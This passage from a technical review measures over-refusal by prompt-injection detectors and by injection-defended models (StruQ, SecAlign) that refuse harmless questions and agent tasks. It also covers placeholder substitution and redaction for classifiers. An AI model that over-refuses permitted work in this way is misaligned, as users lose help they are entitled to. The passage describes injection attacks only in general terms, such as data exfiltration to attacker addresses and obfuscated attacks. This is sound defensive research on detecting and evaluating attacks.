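The detector flagged 35.7% of NotInject before step 2 and 12.7% after step 4, while the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. This improvement required retraining from scratch. When Li and Liu only continued training the biased detector on the new sentences, it still flagged 31.9%. An existing technique for removing shortcuts lowered the figure to 13.3%, but it also cut the share of attacks caught to 65.5%.

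Training data can easily create over-defence. The extra injections in step 1 raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0%, but they also raised the false positive rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%, probably because the new examples in those formats were all attacks.

The number of added sentences matters too.

| Harmless sentences generated | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
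| 0 | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Using more than 500 sentences reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy, but they calculated that average on the same test sets they used to compare InjecGuard with its rivals, which favours InjecGuard. Their headline margin of 30.8% over ProtectAI v2, the best open detector, is a relative improvement, equal to 19.7 percentage points of average accuracy. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the detector under that new name and reports a margin of 30.4%.

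A more serious concern is that GPT-4o-mini wrote both NotInject and the corrective training sentences, from the same prompt. The detector may have learned to treat sentences in this style as harmless, rather than to disregard trigger words in general. On difficult harmless texts from PINT, a benchmark that Li and Liu did not write, the method lowered the false positive rate only from 12.1% to 8.9%. InjecGuard also flagged 23.9% of harmless requests from WildGuard, another outside collection, only slightly less than ProtectAI v2's 24.8%.

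### Position, trigger words and topic

Li, Yu and their co-authors looked for shortcuts other than words. They tested five detectors and two methods that retrain the LLM itself. StruQ trains a model to obey only the instruction field of a prompt, not the data field, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions over those that follow them. These methods do not produce classifiers, but the models learn from similar collections of attacks and can pick up the same shortcuts.

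To test the effect of a question's position in the prompt, the researchers put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and scored each answer separately. They counted a question as refused if they could not extract an answer to it. The table gives refusal rates on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
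|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The rise is large, but the Llama test does not isolate the effect of position. Its template put the second question in a separate field named "input", which these defences teach the model to treat as data, so the model may have skipped the question because of its field rather than its position. The Mistral results are better evidence because that template kept both questions in one instruction block. According to the paper's appendix, the undefended models were also given only one question at a time, so their results are not a matched comparison. A further test with five questions per prompt partly makes up for this. The undefended Mistral kept answering throughout,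 whereas the StruQ version's answer rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards. Because every missing answer counts as a refusal, the refusal figures also include cut-off or badly formatted answers.

Li and colleagues compared false alarms on ordinary harmless texts with false alarms on the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words. They then deleted the trigger words and ran the detectors again.

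| Detector | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Three trigger words | Same sentences without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's main claim is that a single trigger word can raise wrongful refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from comparing two different sets of texts, one of which has three trigger words per sentence. Deleting the trigger words is a fairer test because the rest of the sentence stays the same. The largest effect in that test is 30 points, for ProtectAI v2. LakeraGuard still flagged nearly half of the sentences after their trigger words were deleted, so it was reacting to something else. In Li and Liu's earlier test, it flagged only 20.4% of the same sentences with all three trigger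 words included. The company may have changed the service since then.

Trigger words were a less consistent problem for the retrained LLMs. When prompted to judge whether each sentence was an injection, the undefended Llama wrongly classified 8 of the 113 sentences as injections, compared with 14 for the StruQ version and 18 for the SecAlign version. For Mistral, the corresponding counts were 3, 17 and 0.

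The evidence that topic acts as a spurious cue is the weakest. The researchers predicted that defended models would do worse on subjects missing from their training data, and tested them on science, general-knowledge and mathematics exams. Llama's average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign, and Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the drop could be a general loss of ability. One of the three exams, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, could not show a loss because even the undefended models got every problem wrong.

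Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested the same defences in agents. Models defended with StruQ or SecAlign failed to produce a valid first action on 46% to 77% of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with about 3% for undefended models. They also refused between 25% and 71% of 61 harmless technical texts containing phrases such as "override timeout settings", while the undefended versions refused none. This kind of training does not always cause over-defence. Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained on a newer Llama model, produced a valid first action 94.8% of the time and refused almost none of the technical texts.

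### Seven detectors on five stress sets

Shire and Kim's benchmark, PIDS-Bench, measures over-defence alongside other failures. They trained the word-count model, the fine-tuned DeBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. They trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT with five random seeds each and averaged the results. They also tested ProtectAI v2, Deepset's detector, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 as released. They tested each detector on an ordinary test split and five stress sets.

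| Stress set | Texts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard harmless texts | 1,472 | harmless prompts about security, system prompts or model behaviour |
| Domain shift | 2,000 | medicine, law, finance and code, half of them attacks |
| Structural shift | 1,998 | prompts wrapped in a data format, padded with other text or given an official-looking opening, half of them attacks |
| Obfuscated attacks | 405 | attacks with substituted or invisible characters |
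| Balanced kinds of attack | 2,297 | six kinds of attack in similar numbers, plus harmless prompts |

For the hard harmless set, Shire and Kim wrote 600 prompts to look as much like attacks as a harmless prompt can. They took the other 872 from three public collections, keeping prompts about security, instructions or prompt design, whether or not a detector would flag them. Two annotators independently checked whether a sample of 200 texts was harmless and agreed on 199, so wrong labels cannot explain high false positive rates.

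| Detector | F1, ordinary test | External harmless texts flagged | Curated harmless texts flagged | Structural shift, harmless texts flagged | Obfuscated attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% | 98.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% | 90.6% |
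| Deepset | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% | 97.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 48.4% |

The two detectors with an F1 above 0.98 flagged between a third and a half of the external harmless texts. On the ordinary test, DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of harmless texts.

Shire and Kim attribute the false alarms to training specifically on injections, because PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which have broader safety aims, flag fewer of the hard texts overall than the detectors Shire and Kim trained. The results on the external texts don't fit this explanation well, because ProtectAI v2 is also an injection detector and has the lowest false positive rate on those texts. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 also catch fewer than half of the attacks in the ordinary test, and a detector that flags little usually has few false alarms.

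On the domain set, DistilBERT fails in opposite ways on code and legal texts. On code, its recall falls to 43.5%, with a false positive rate of 2.9%. On legal texts, it catches 99.2% of attacks but flags 25.4% of harmless passages, and this false positive rate varies widely between training runs. The word-count model has a recall of 91.6% on code and flags 25.2% of harmless legal passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks in each domain's vocabulary, so the recall figures reflect only one model's version of such attacks.

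False alarms are worst under structural shift. The harmless half consists of texts from the hard set. DeBERTa flags about 38% of these in their original form, 71.9% when they are wrapped in JSON (a common format for tool results), 79.6% when other text surrounds them, and 91.8% when they begin like an official instruction. JSON wrapping cannot make a harmless text suspicious, though an official-looking opening arguably could. Nobody knows how often real traffic looks like these constructed examples.

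Obfuscation barely affected the detectors that Shire and Kim trained, but this is a weak test because the training data already contained the same kinds of character changes. Recall also varied little across the six kinds of attack, staying between 0.958 and 1.000 for both neural detectors.

### Is the threshold to blame?

Shire and Kim argue that these false alarms come from what the detectors learned, not from a badly placed threshold, and they give three pieces of evidence about the scores. A badly placed threshold could in principle cause all the false alarms if the harmless texts scored just above it and the attacks far above.

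In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the hard harmless texts a score of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1. Few scored in between, so moving the threshold within that range changes little.

They also tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for every training run of each detector. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and a false positive rate of at most 0.10 on the external harmless texts. When F1 was at least 0.95, the lowest false positive rate averaged 0.226 for DeBERTa and 0.277 for DistilBERT, and was 0.241 for the word-count model. The lowest rate in any single run was 0.123, for DistilBERT.

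The remaining evidence is a recalibration. Let z be the number that a detector computes before converting it into a score. Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T, chosen so that the reported confidence better matches how often the detector is right:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

For DeBERTa, T was 2.02. Temperature scaling halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but the false positive rate on the hard texts stayed at exactly 38.25%. Dividing z by a positive number never changes its sign, so the same texts score above 0.5 before and after. Scaling also keeps the texts in the same order, so no threshold gives a result after scaling that wasn't available before.

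The threshold search shows that a better threshold would not fix the problem, at least at that level of F1. Accepting more missed attacks leaves more room to lower the false positive rate. When Shire and Kim chose thresholds using the hard texts' labels, which no real deployment can do, DistilBERT's false positive rate on the whole hard set fell to 0.10 and even 0.05, but with a recall of 0.789 on ordinary attacks.

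The search cannot show which learned features cause the errors. Only the word-count model has readable weights, and Shire and Kim hypothesize that the neural detectors use similar cues. They found one pattern that supports this. They marked external prompts that give the model a persona, set up a fictional scene or order it to run something, all of which are also common in attacks. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the others. Within a single slice of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the figures were 62.7% and 38.3%, so the wording matters even when the source is the same.

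The false alarm rate also varied by source. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the external prompts from LMSYS (a collection of real chatbot conversations), 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. The training data contain rewritten texts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS, so lack of coverage could cause some of the false alarms, as it may have done in Fomin's tests. Every harmless training text is also a GPT-4o-mini rewrite, while the 664 LMSYS prompts are in their users' own words, so the detectors may partly be reacting to unpolished human writing. Training on harmless texts in their original wording would test this, but Shire and Kim did not do so.

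### Training on hard harmless examples

If detectors over-block because their training data lacks harmless texts that resemble attacks, adding some should help. Shire and Kim added 419 curated examples and retrained both neural detectors, keeping everything else the same.

| | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated harmless texts flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
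| External harmless texts flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1, ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, domain shift | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

False alarms almost vanished on the curated texts but hardly changed on the external ones, so a developer who tested only on curated texts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. DistilBERT's 7-point drop on external texts could be due to chance across five training runs (p = 0.13). Training with 100, 200, 300 or 419 examples made no systematic difference on the external texts, so the small size of the set alone does not explain the problem.

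InjecGuard likewise improved a lot on sentences written by the model that generated its training examples, but only a little on PINT. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report more encouraging results in *CAPTURE*. Their detector, trained on examples generated for particular contexts, made far fewer errors of both kinds on their own test sets and also did well on outside benchmarks. Instead of adding examples, developers can mask the misleading words before classification.

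Shire and Kim leave open whether hard examples from the same kinds of source as the external texts would work where curated ones did not. They also did not retrain with each source left out, examine the internals of the neural detectors to find the features responsible, or test obfuscation methods that were not in the training data. Their attacker does not adapt to the detector, and all their texts are single messages in English.

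Nor do their results give the false positive rate of a working system, which depends on how much of its harmless text resembles the hard set. If a share s does, DeBERTa's overall rate would be roughly

false positive rate ≈ s × 31.4% + (1 − s) × 1.2%

A bakery's assistant, with s at 1%, would flag about 1.5% of harmless texts, while a security team's assistant, with s at 50%, would flag about 16%. Shire and Kim had no real traffic from which to estimate s.

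## Placeholder substitution and sparse data

Placeholder substitution replaces each specific value in a text with a label for its type, so that "40 euros" becomes [AMOUNT]. This leaves a classifier with fewer distinct forms to learn. Researchers who build dialogue systems call this delexicalisation, and they used it mainly against data sparsity, meaning too few training examples of each distinct form.

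Take an assistant that sends money on request. Suppose its users phrase the request in 40 ways, and each request names one of 200 recipients, one of 100 amounts and one of 30 dates. The number of distinct requests is

40 × 200 × 100 × 30 = 24,000,000

A training set of 10,000 examples covers at most 0.04% of them. If all requests are equally likely, the expected number of identical pairs in the set is

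(10,000 × 9,999 / 2) / 24,000,000 ≈ 2.1

so almost nothing repeats. After substitution only the 40 phrasings remain, with 250 examples each on average.

The count of distinct requests overstates the problem for a model that reads words instead of memorising whole requests. In the same 10,000 examples, each recipient appears about 50 times, each amount 100 times and each date 333 times. The main difficulty is a new recipient, because a word-count classifier has no weight for a name missing from its training data and ignores it. Substitution replaces the new name with the same placeholder as the other 200. Rare phrasings stay rare, however, because substitution changes only the values.

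### The procedure

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the procedure that removes personal data from text before it reaches an LLM. A classifier needs the same steps. The example request is "Pay Marta Silva 40 euros on 3 June and copy in Tom Reed".

1. Find the values. Regular expressions, which are patterns such as "digits followed by a currency", find amounts, dates, phone numbers and email addresses. Names have no fixed shape, so they need a named-entity recogniser, a model that marks the names of people, places and organisations in running text. A list of known values, such as the user's contacts, catches names that the system already holds.
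2. Give each value a type. Here there are two people, an amount and a date.
3. Settle overlaps. If two finders mark overlapping stretches of text, Yashwant and colleagues keep the one that starts earlier, or the longer one if both start at the same point.
4. Replace each value with a numbered placeholder and store the pairs in a table. The classifier then reads "Pay [PERSON_1] [AMOUNT_1] on [DATE_1] and copy in [PERSON_2]".
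5. Classify. An intent parser returns "send payment" with [PERSON_1] as the recipient.
6. Restore the values from the table, so that the payment goes to Marta Silva.

The developer has to prepare the training data in the same way, because a model trained on ordinary text has not learned what a placeholder stands for. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) tested a named-entity recogniser without retraining it, and it never labelled [PERSON] as a name. Its agreement score on one set of texts was 0.611 when realistic fake names replaced the real ones and 0.004 when placeholders replaced them.

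Numbered placeholders such as [PERSON_1] keep different people distinct. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of substitution on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with bare category labels and 0.52 with the same [REDACTED] mark for everything. Numbering can still give the same person two labels. In Yashwant and colleagues' scheme, a full name becomes [PERSON_1] wherever it occurs, but the first name alone becomes [PERSON_2].

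### When the value finder is wrong

The classifier receives any mistake from the first two steps as if it were part of the request. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of redaction models into missed values, harmless text masked by mistake, values given the wrong type, and placeholders inserted where the text had no value. Value finders also get the boundaries of a value wrong. For the payments assistant, the errors would look like this:

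| Error | What the parser reads | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missed value | "Pay Marta Silva [AMOUNT_1]" | The parser meets a form that its training data lacked |
| Harmless text masked | "Pay the [PERSON_1] invoice", from "Pay the pallet jack invoice" | The assistant pays a person named "jack" |
| Wrong type | "Pay Tom in [PERSON_1]", from "Pay Tom in June" | The parser takes a month for a second recipient |
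| Value cut short | "Pay [PERSON_1] Silva" | The assistant looks up "Marta" and may find another Marta |

Yashwant and colleagues found that spaCy, a widely used open-source language library, labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person and sometimes extended a name across a line break into the address below. They fixed both errors with hand-written rules, and they expect every project to need its own list. The anonymiser that Deußer and colleagues used mistook classes of protein for products, so it replaced three of the four answer options in a medical exam question with product placeholders.

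Restoration cannot repair the finder's errors, because the table returns whatever the finder stored. A parser can therefore be perfectly accurate on placeholder text and still output the wrong recipient.

Errors also add up across a text. If the finder catches each value with probability r, independently of the others, it catches all k values in a text with probability

r^k

Deußer and colleagues report a recall of just over 91% for their anonymiser. At that rate, a payment request with three values would be fully masked only 75% of the time (0.91³). About 2,500 of the 10,000 training examples would keep at least one raw value, and each of the 40 clean forms would have about 188 examples instead of 250. In a document with 26 values, even an anonymiser with 99% recall would miss at least one 23% of the time. The misses will probably also cluster on unusual names, where masking would help a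 small classifier most.

### Experiments from dialogue and semantic parsing

In the late 2010s, many parsers were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence word by word, and developers trained them almost entirely on labelled requests. Such a network cannot output a film title that is not in its vocabulary. *Practical Semantic Parsing for Spoken Language Understanding* (Damonte, Chung and Goel, 2019) compared two remedies. The first, substitution, used spaCy to find names and replaced each with its type. The second, a copy mechanism, let the parser copy a word directly from the user's sentence into its output, even if the word was not in its vocabulary.

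Their data were eight small sets of questions on subjects such as calendars and housing, one set of questions about maps, and five sets of requests to a commercial assistant. The table gives the percentage of test sentences whose whole output was correct, for seven of the 14 sets.

| Data set | Training sentences | Distinct words | No remedy | Placeholders | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 535 | 114 | 38.1 | 4.2 | 32.1 |
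| Housing | 601 | 109 | 19.0 | 6.9 | 21.2 |
| Blocks | 1,276 | 99 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| Maps | 1,200 | 280 | 44.9 | 46.4 | 60.7 |
| Closet (assistant) | 943 | 107 | 17.6 | 29.2 | 44.1 |
| Cinema (assistant) | 13,180 | 923 | 31.5 | 35.7 | 56.9 |
| Search (assistant) | 23,706 | 1,780 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 52.7 |

Copying beat placeholders on 13 of the 14 sets, all but blocks. Placeholders were worse than no remedy on eight sets, better on five and equal on one. Damonte and colleagues call the collapse on calendar and housing unexpected and do not explain it. One likely reason is that these sets had little sparsity to reduce, since the calendar questions use only 114 different words. The bare type labels may also have made questions with two dates ambiguous, and spaCy may have masked a name in one sentence but not in another.

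Placeholders helped on closet (943 sentences) and cinema (13,180) but hurt on search, the largest set, so training set size did not determine whether they helped. Copying suits requests to an assistant because every value in the correct output appears in the user's sentence, but on all eight small question sets, a simpler version of the parser with neither placeholders nor copying did better.

Some values, such as the text of a message, can't all be listed in advance. Earlier systems compared the request with a list of known values and replaced the longest match with a placeholder, which fails on any value not on the list. *Iterative Delexicalization for Improved Spoken Language Understanding* (Ray, Shen and Jin, 2019) instead lets the parser find the value itself, in several passes.

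1. Train the parser on the original requests together with masked copies. In the copies, replace each value only some of the time (with a probability of 0.75, for example), so that the parser does not come to depend on placeholders appearing together.
2. When a request arrives, match it against known values. For each match, keep one version with the placeholder and one without, in case the match is wrong.
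3. Parse every version and score the parser's confidence.
4. Make new versions by replacing whatever the parser labelled as a value, and by widening a placeholder over neighbouring words whose labels are uncertain.
5. Repeat until the best score stops rising, and use the parse with that score.

For a version with n words, let E_t be the entropy of the parser's label probabilities for word t, which is near zero when the parser strongly favours one label and high when it is torn between several. The confidence is

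score = n / (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_n)

For "text Marta the tasting has moved to noon", the parser might first label only "moved to noon" as part of the message. It would replace those words with [MESSAGE] and then extend the placeholder to the left, because its labels for "the tasting has" are still uncertain. Two or three passes were usually enough, and the average request took about 0.08 seconds.

Ray and colleagues tested this on SNIPS, a public set of voice-assistant requests, and on 1,191 requests from their own Facebook data set, in which message texts make up 60% of the values.

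| Method | SNIPS, slot F1 | SNIPS, intents correct | Facebook, slot F1 | Facebook, intents correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | 90.64% | 98.00% | 84.46% | 93.80% |
| One-pass matching | 92.56% | 98.29% | 85.65% | 94.31% |
| Iterative replacement | 93.24% | 98.57% | 89.22% | 94.82% |

The method mostly helped with free text. On one split of the Facebook data, F1 on message texts rose from 85.16% to 91.25%, while F1 on the other slots fell from 96.8% to 95.4%. On SNIPS, the parser identified the correct intent for four more requests out of 700. The method also assumes that a correct replacement makes the parser more confident, so it will stop at the wrong version of a request if the parser is confidently wrong.

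A third experiment shows how much depends on the value finder. In *Delexicalized Paraphrase Generation*, Yu, Arkoudas and Hamza (2020) trained a model at Amazon to reword Alexa commands such as "play SLOT1 by SLOT2". With numbered slots, the model kept the right slots in its rewording 99.98% of the time, compared with 85% to 92% for three versions with a copy mechanism. This reverses Damonte and colleagues' ranking, most likely because human annotators had already marked the slots in the Alexa data, whereas Damonte and colleagues relied on spaCy to find them. The tasks also differ, since rewording a command is easier than building its logical form.

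### What pretraining changed

Modern encoders and LLMs have two advantages over those parsers. They split rare words into pieces called subwords, so no name is entirely outside the vocabulary, and they have already learned from pretraining on general text how names, dates and sums are used in sentences.

In *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation*, Zhou and Lampouras (2021) separated the effects of the two. Their models turned database records into sentences, and some test records came from subject categories absent from the training data. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely its word sequences match those in a reference text.

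| Model | English, seen categories | English, unseen | Russian, seen categories | Russian, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords only | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Placeholders, no pretraining | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Pretrained (mBART) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Pretrained, with placeholders | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Splitting words into pieces did almost nothing for unseen categories. Placeholders helped considerably, though in English, pretraining helped much more. Once the model was pretrained, placeholders raised the score by only 0.03 in English but by 0.26 in Russian. Zhou and Lampouras point out that mBART's pretraining text contained about twice as much English as Russian. The English gain also depended on a second pretrained model that fitted each restored value to its sentence. A simpler combination of placeholders and mBART scored 0.52 on unseen English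 categories, below mBART alone. These results are for text generation, so they can only suggest how a classifier would behave.

### Redaction pipelines

Placeholders are common again because companies want to keep personal data out of the documents they send to LLMs run by other companies. This work provides the best recent measurements of value finders.

Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 personal values. All four also searched for the CV owner's name, which the system already knew. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, combines patterns with a named-entity recogniser.

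| Design | Values caught | Median time per CV |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, regular expressions for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy's recogniser for names, regular expressions for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The regular expressions missed one value per CV, the name of the person giving a reference. In Yashwant and colleagues' setup, the median LLM call took 9,120 ms, so even Presidio added only 0.4%. A small encoder that screens every tool result runs much faster, so the same added 13 to 38 ms would be a far larger share of its running time. The perfect recall comes from short, uniform CVs with few different names, and they expect misses on real text.

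Model size also matters most in the other timings. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), placeholder substitution with a named-entity recogniser took a median of 14 to 28 ms, and 1.7 to 2.5 seconds when a local language model also rephrased the text. The redaction LLMs that Garza and colleagues timed took 1.5 to 7.9 seconds per 150 tokens. In *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model redacted real messages from the chat service Discord with 87.6% accuracy in 15.6 seconds, while the much smaller T5 reached 78.8% in 1.46 seconds.

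Larger models do not reliably find more of the values to be replaced. Garza and colleagues recommend fine-tuned LLMs, but *RedactionBench* (2026) found that small language models fine-tuned for the task did worse than even smaller encoders. When Garza and colleagues tested on an outside English data set, recall fell for every model, including a BERT recogniser (from 98% to 74%) and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (from 96% to 70%). Like the detector behind it, the value finder is a learned classifier affected by distribution shift.

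Longer and messier documents are harder still. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested five open tools and a set of regular expressions on 1,000 synthetic documents in Russian and 1,000 in British English. The best existing tool left at least one whole value visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. On English documents with typos, double spaces or unusual number formats, the share was 86%, compared with 38% on clean ones. Beskorovainyi's own tool left values visible in 0.3% of Russian and 0.2% of English documents, but he developed it on documents from the same generator.

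Two LLMs wrote summaries and letters from documents that Beskorovainyi's tool had masked with placeholders. In 760 English answers, the tool restored all but one of the placeholders it had issued. In Russian, it restored only about 95% of the name placeholders with either LLM, mostly because it put surnames into the wrong grammatical form. One of the LLMs also wrote 106 placeholders that the tool had never issued, such as a second organisation in a document that named only one. An intent parser that did this would return a slot containing a placeholder that matches no original value.

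Even one name that redaction misses breaches privacy, but a classifier may still label the text correctly. The redaction figures therefore measure how often a classifier would receive partly masked text, but they don't measure how often it would then be wrong.

Some privacy tools now insert realistic fake values instead of placeholders. Sadani and Kumar (2026) chose fake values in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* because placeholders make redacted text much less useful for search and for training named-entity recognisers. Fake values do not reduce data sparsity, since the classifier still receives a different name each time.

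### Which classifiers still benefit

The sparsity argument still holds for a model that learns its vocabulary from the labelled data alone, such as logistic regression on word counts or a small network trained from scratch. Damonte and colleagues' results show that the number of training examples is a poor guide to whether such a model needs placeholders. The share of values in new traffic that are missing from the training data is a better guide. If 200 recipients account for nearly all payments, 10,000 examples already include each of them about 50 times. If most payments go to someone new, more examples of old recipients will not help, but placeholders will if the finder is accurate. Regular expressions are well suited to finding amounts, dates and account numbers. For names and free text, training on both raw and masked copies, as Ray and colleagues did, is safer because a missed value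 then does not produce an entirely unfamiliar input.

The case for placeholders is weaker with a fine-tuned encoder. Zhou and Lampouras's English results suggest a small gain at best, which the value finder's errors could easily cancel. Their Russian results suggest that placeholders are worth testing for kinds of text that were rare in pretraining, which might also include specialised codes and product names. None of these experiments involved training an injection detector or an action classifier, so a developer would have to compare versions with and without placeholders on text from new sources.

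The argument does not apply to an LLM that parses or judges from a written instruction, because it has no task-specific training set that could be too sparse, so masking can only remove information. Across Deußer and colleagues' eleven benchmarks, numbered placeholders lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-72B by 6.9 points and that of a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model by 2.3. A developer might accept that loss to protect personal data or to keep untrusted text away from a model that plans actions.

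## What placeholders do to spurious correlation

Placeholder substitution can also hide values that a classifier might use as a shortcut. Suppose a set of injections sends stolen data to 20 email addresses that its compilers made up. A detector trained on the set can score well by memorising those addresses, but it will then miss an attacker who uses a different one. If every address in the training data is replaced with [EMAIL], the detector cannot memorise them.

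### The argument for masking

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. In the training data, some names and values go with one label by accident.
2. The accident does not repeat in use, so a classifier that relies on it makes more errors there.
3. Substitution removes the names and values from the input.
4. The rest of the text is enough to determine the label.
5. Therefore a classifier trained on masked text must learn from the rest of the text, and what it learns works better on new sources.

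Accidental associations are common. *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (Suntwal, Paul and colleagues, 2019) found that 34 claims in a fact-checking dataset contained the phrase "American Author", and 31 of them had the same label. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) studied a classifier that distinguishes original German texts from German translations of Spanish texts. Earlier work had found that the classifier relied partly on Spanish place names, which don't indicate whether a text is a translation.

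The other premises are weaker. Value finders miss some values, so substitution leaves those in place. The remaining text can also contain shortcuts, including trigger words such as "ignore", which substitution doesn't replace because they are not values. Sometimes the value is the only evidence of an attack, and substitution removes it.

### Why rewriting cannot lower the best achievable error

Let η(x) be the probability that a text x is an attack. The best possible classifier picks the likelier label for each text, so it is wrong about x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Its expected error over all texts, known as the Bayes error, is

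R* = E[ min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) ]

Now let f be a fixed rewriting. A classifier that reads only f(x) must give the same answer to all the texts that f turns into the same string. If it calls such a group of texts harmless, its error on the group is the average of η(x). If it calls them attacks, its error is the average of 1 − η(x). Neither can be smaller than the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), which is the error of the best classifier that reads the original texts. This is true of every group, so the best achievable error after rewriting, R*_f, satisfies

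R*_f ≥ R*

*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result, and *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) gives the exact condition for equality. Rewriting leaves the lowest achievable error unchanged only if it never turns a text that is more likely an attack and a text that is more likely harmless into the same string.

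The inequality compares the best possible classifiers, but a developer has one that learned from n examples. Write R_n(f) for its expected error. The excess over the best achievable error splits into two parts:

R_n(f) − R* = [R_n(f) − R*_f] + [R*_f − R*]

The left-hand bracket is the extra error from learning on limited data, and the right-hand bracket is the extra error from the information that rewriting destroyed. Masking can shrink the left-hand bracket by leaving fewer distinct forms to learn, but the right-hand one is never negative. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a study of how well an eavesdropper can guess which website someone is visiting, justifies rewriting data on the grounds that error estimates on the raw data converge too slowly. Rimanic and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody with unlimited data should transform it, but that with limited data the gain can far outweigh the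 loss. They tested pretrained networks and other transformations of images and text, not placeholders.

Masking can also help under distribution shift. The inequality holds separately for the training distribution and the distribution in use, but it does not determine how well a classifier trained on one will do on the other. The detector that memorised 20 addresses may have a lower error than a masked detector on its training source and a higher error on every other source.

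Masking can also do harm under distribution shift. Rimanic and colleagues give an example of a transformation that loses no accuracy on the data it was made for but makes the two classes indistinguishable on other data. The same could happen with addresses. If every attack in the training data tells the model to ignore its instructions, the wording is enough to identify the attacks, and masking the addresses loses no accuracy. If attackers write ordinary sentences once the detector is in use, the address may be the only clue left. A developer who compared masked and unmasked detectors on a random test split would see no difference.

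### An invoice and an address

Suppose an action classifier receives 1,000 proposed actions that say "Forward the invoice to" followed by an email address, and they differ only in the address. In 900 of them the address belongs to the company's accountants, and in 100 it belongs to an attacker. A classifier that allows only the accountants' addresses makes no errors. If a placeholder replaces each address, all 1,000 actions read "Forward the invoice to [EMAIL]", and the classifier must either allow them all or block them all.

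| Answer to every action | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Attack | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The most accurate rule calls every action harmless and misses every attack, and more training data cannot produce a more accurate one. A well-calibrated classifier would give each action a score of 0.10. Its AUC is 0.5 because no threshold can separate identical texts. If a missed attack is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, blocking every action is the better rule, but then the assistant cannot forward invoices.

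### Accidental and necessary features

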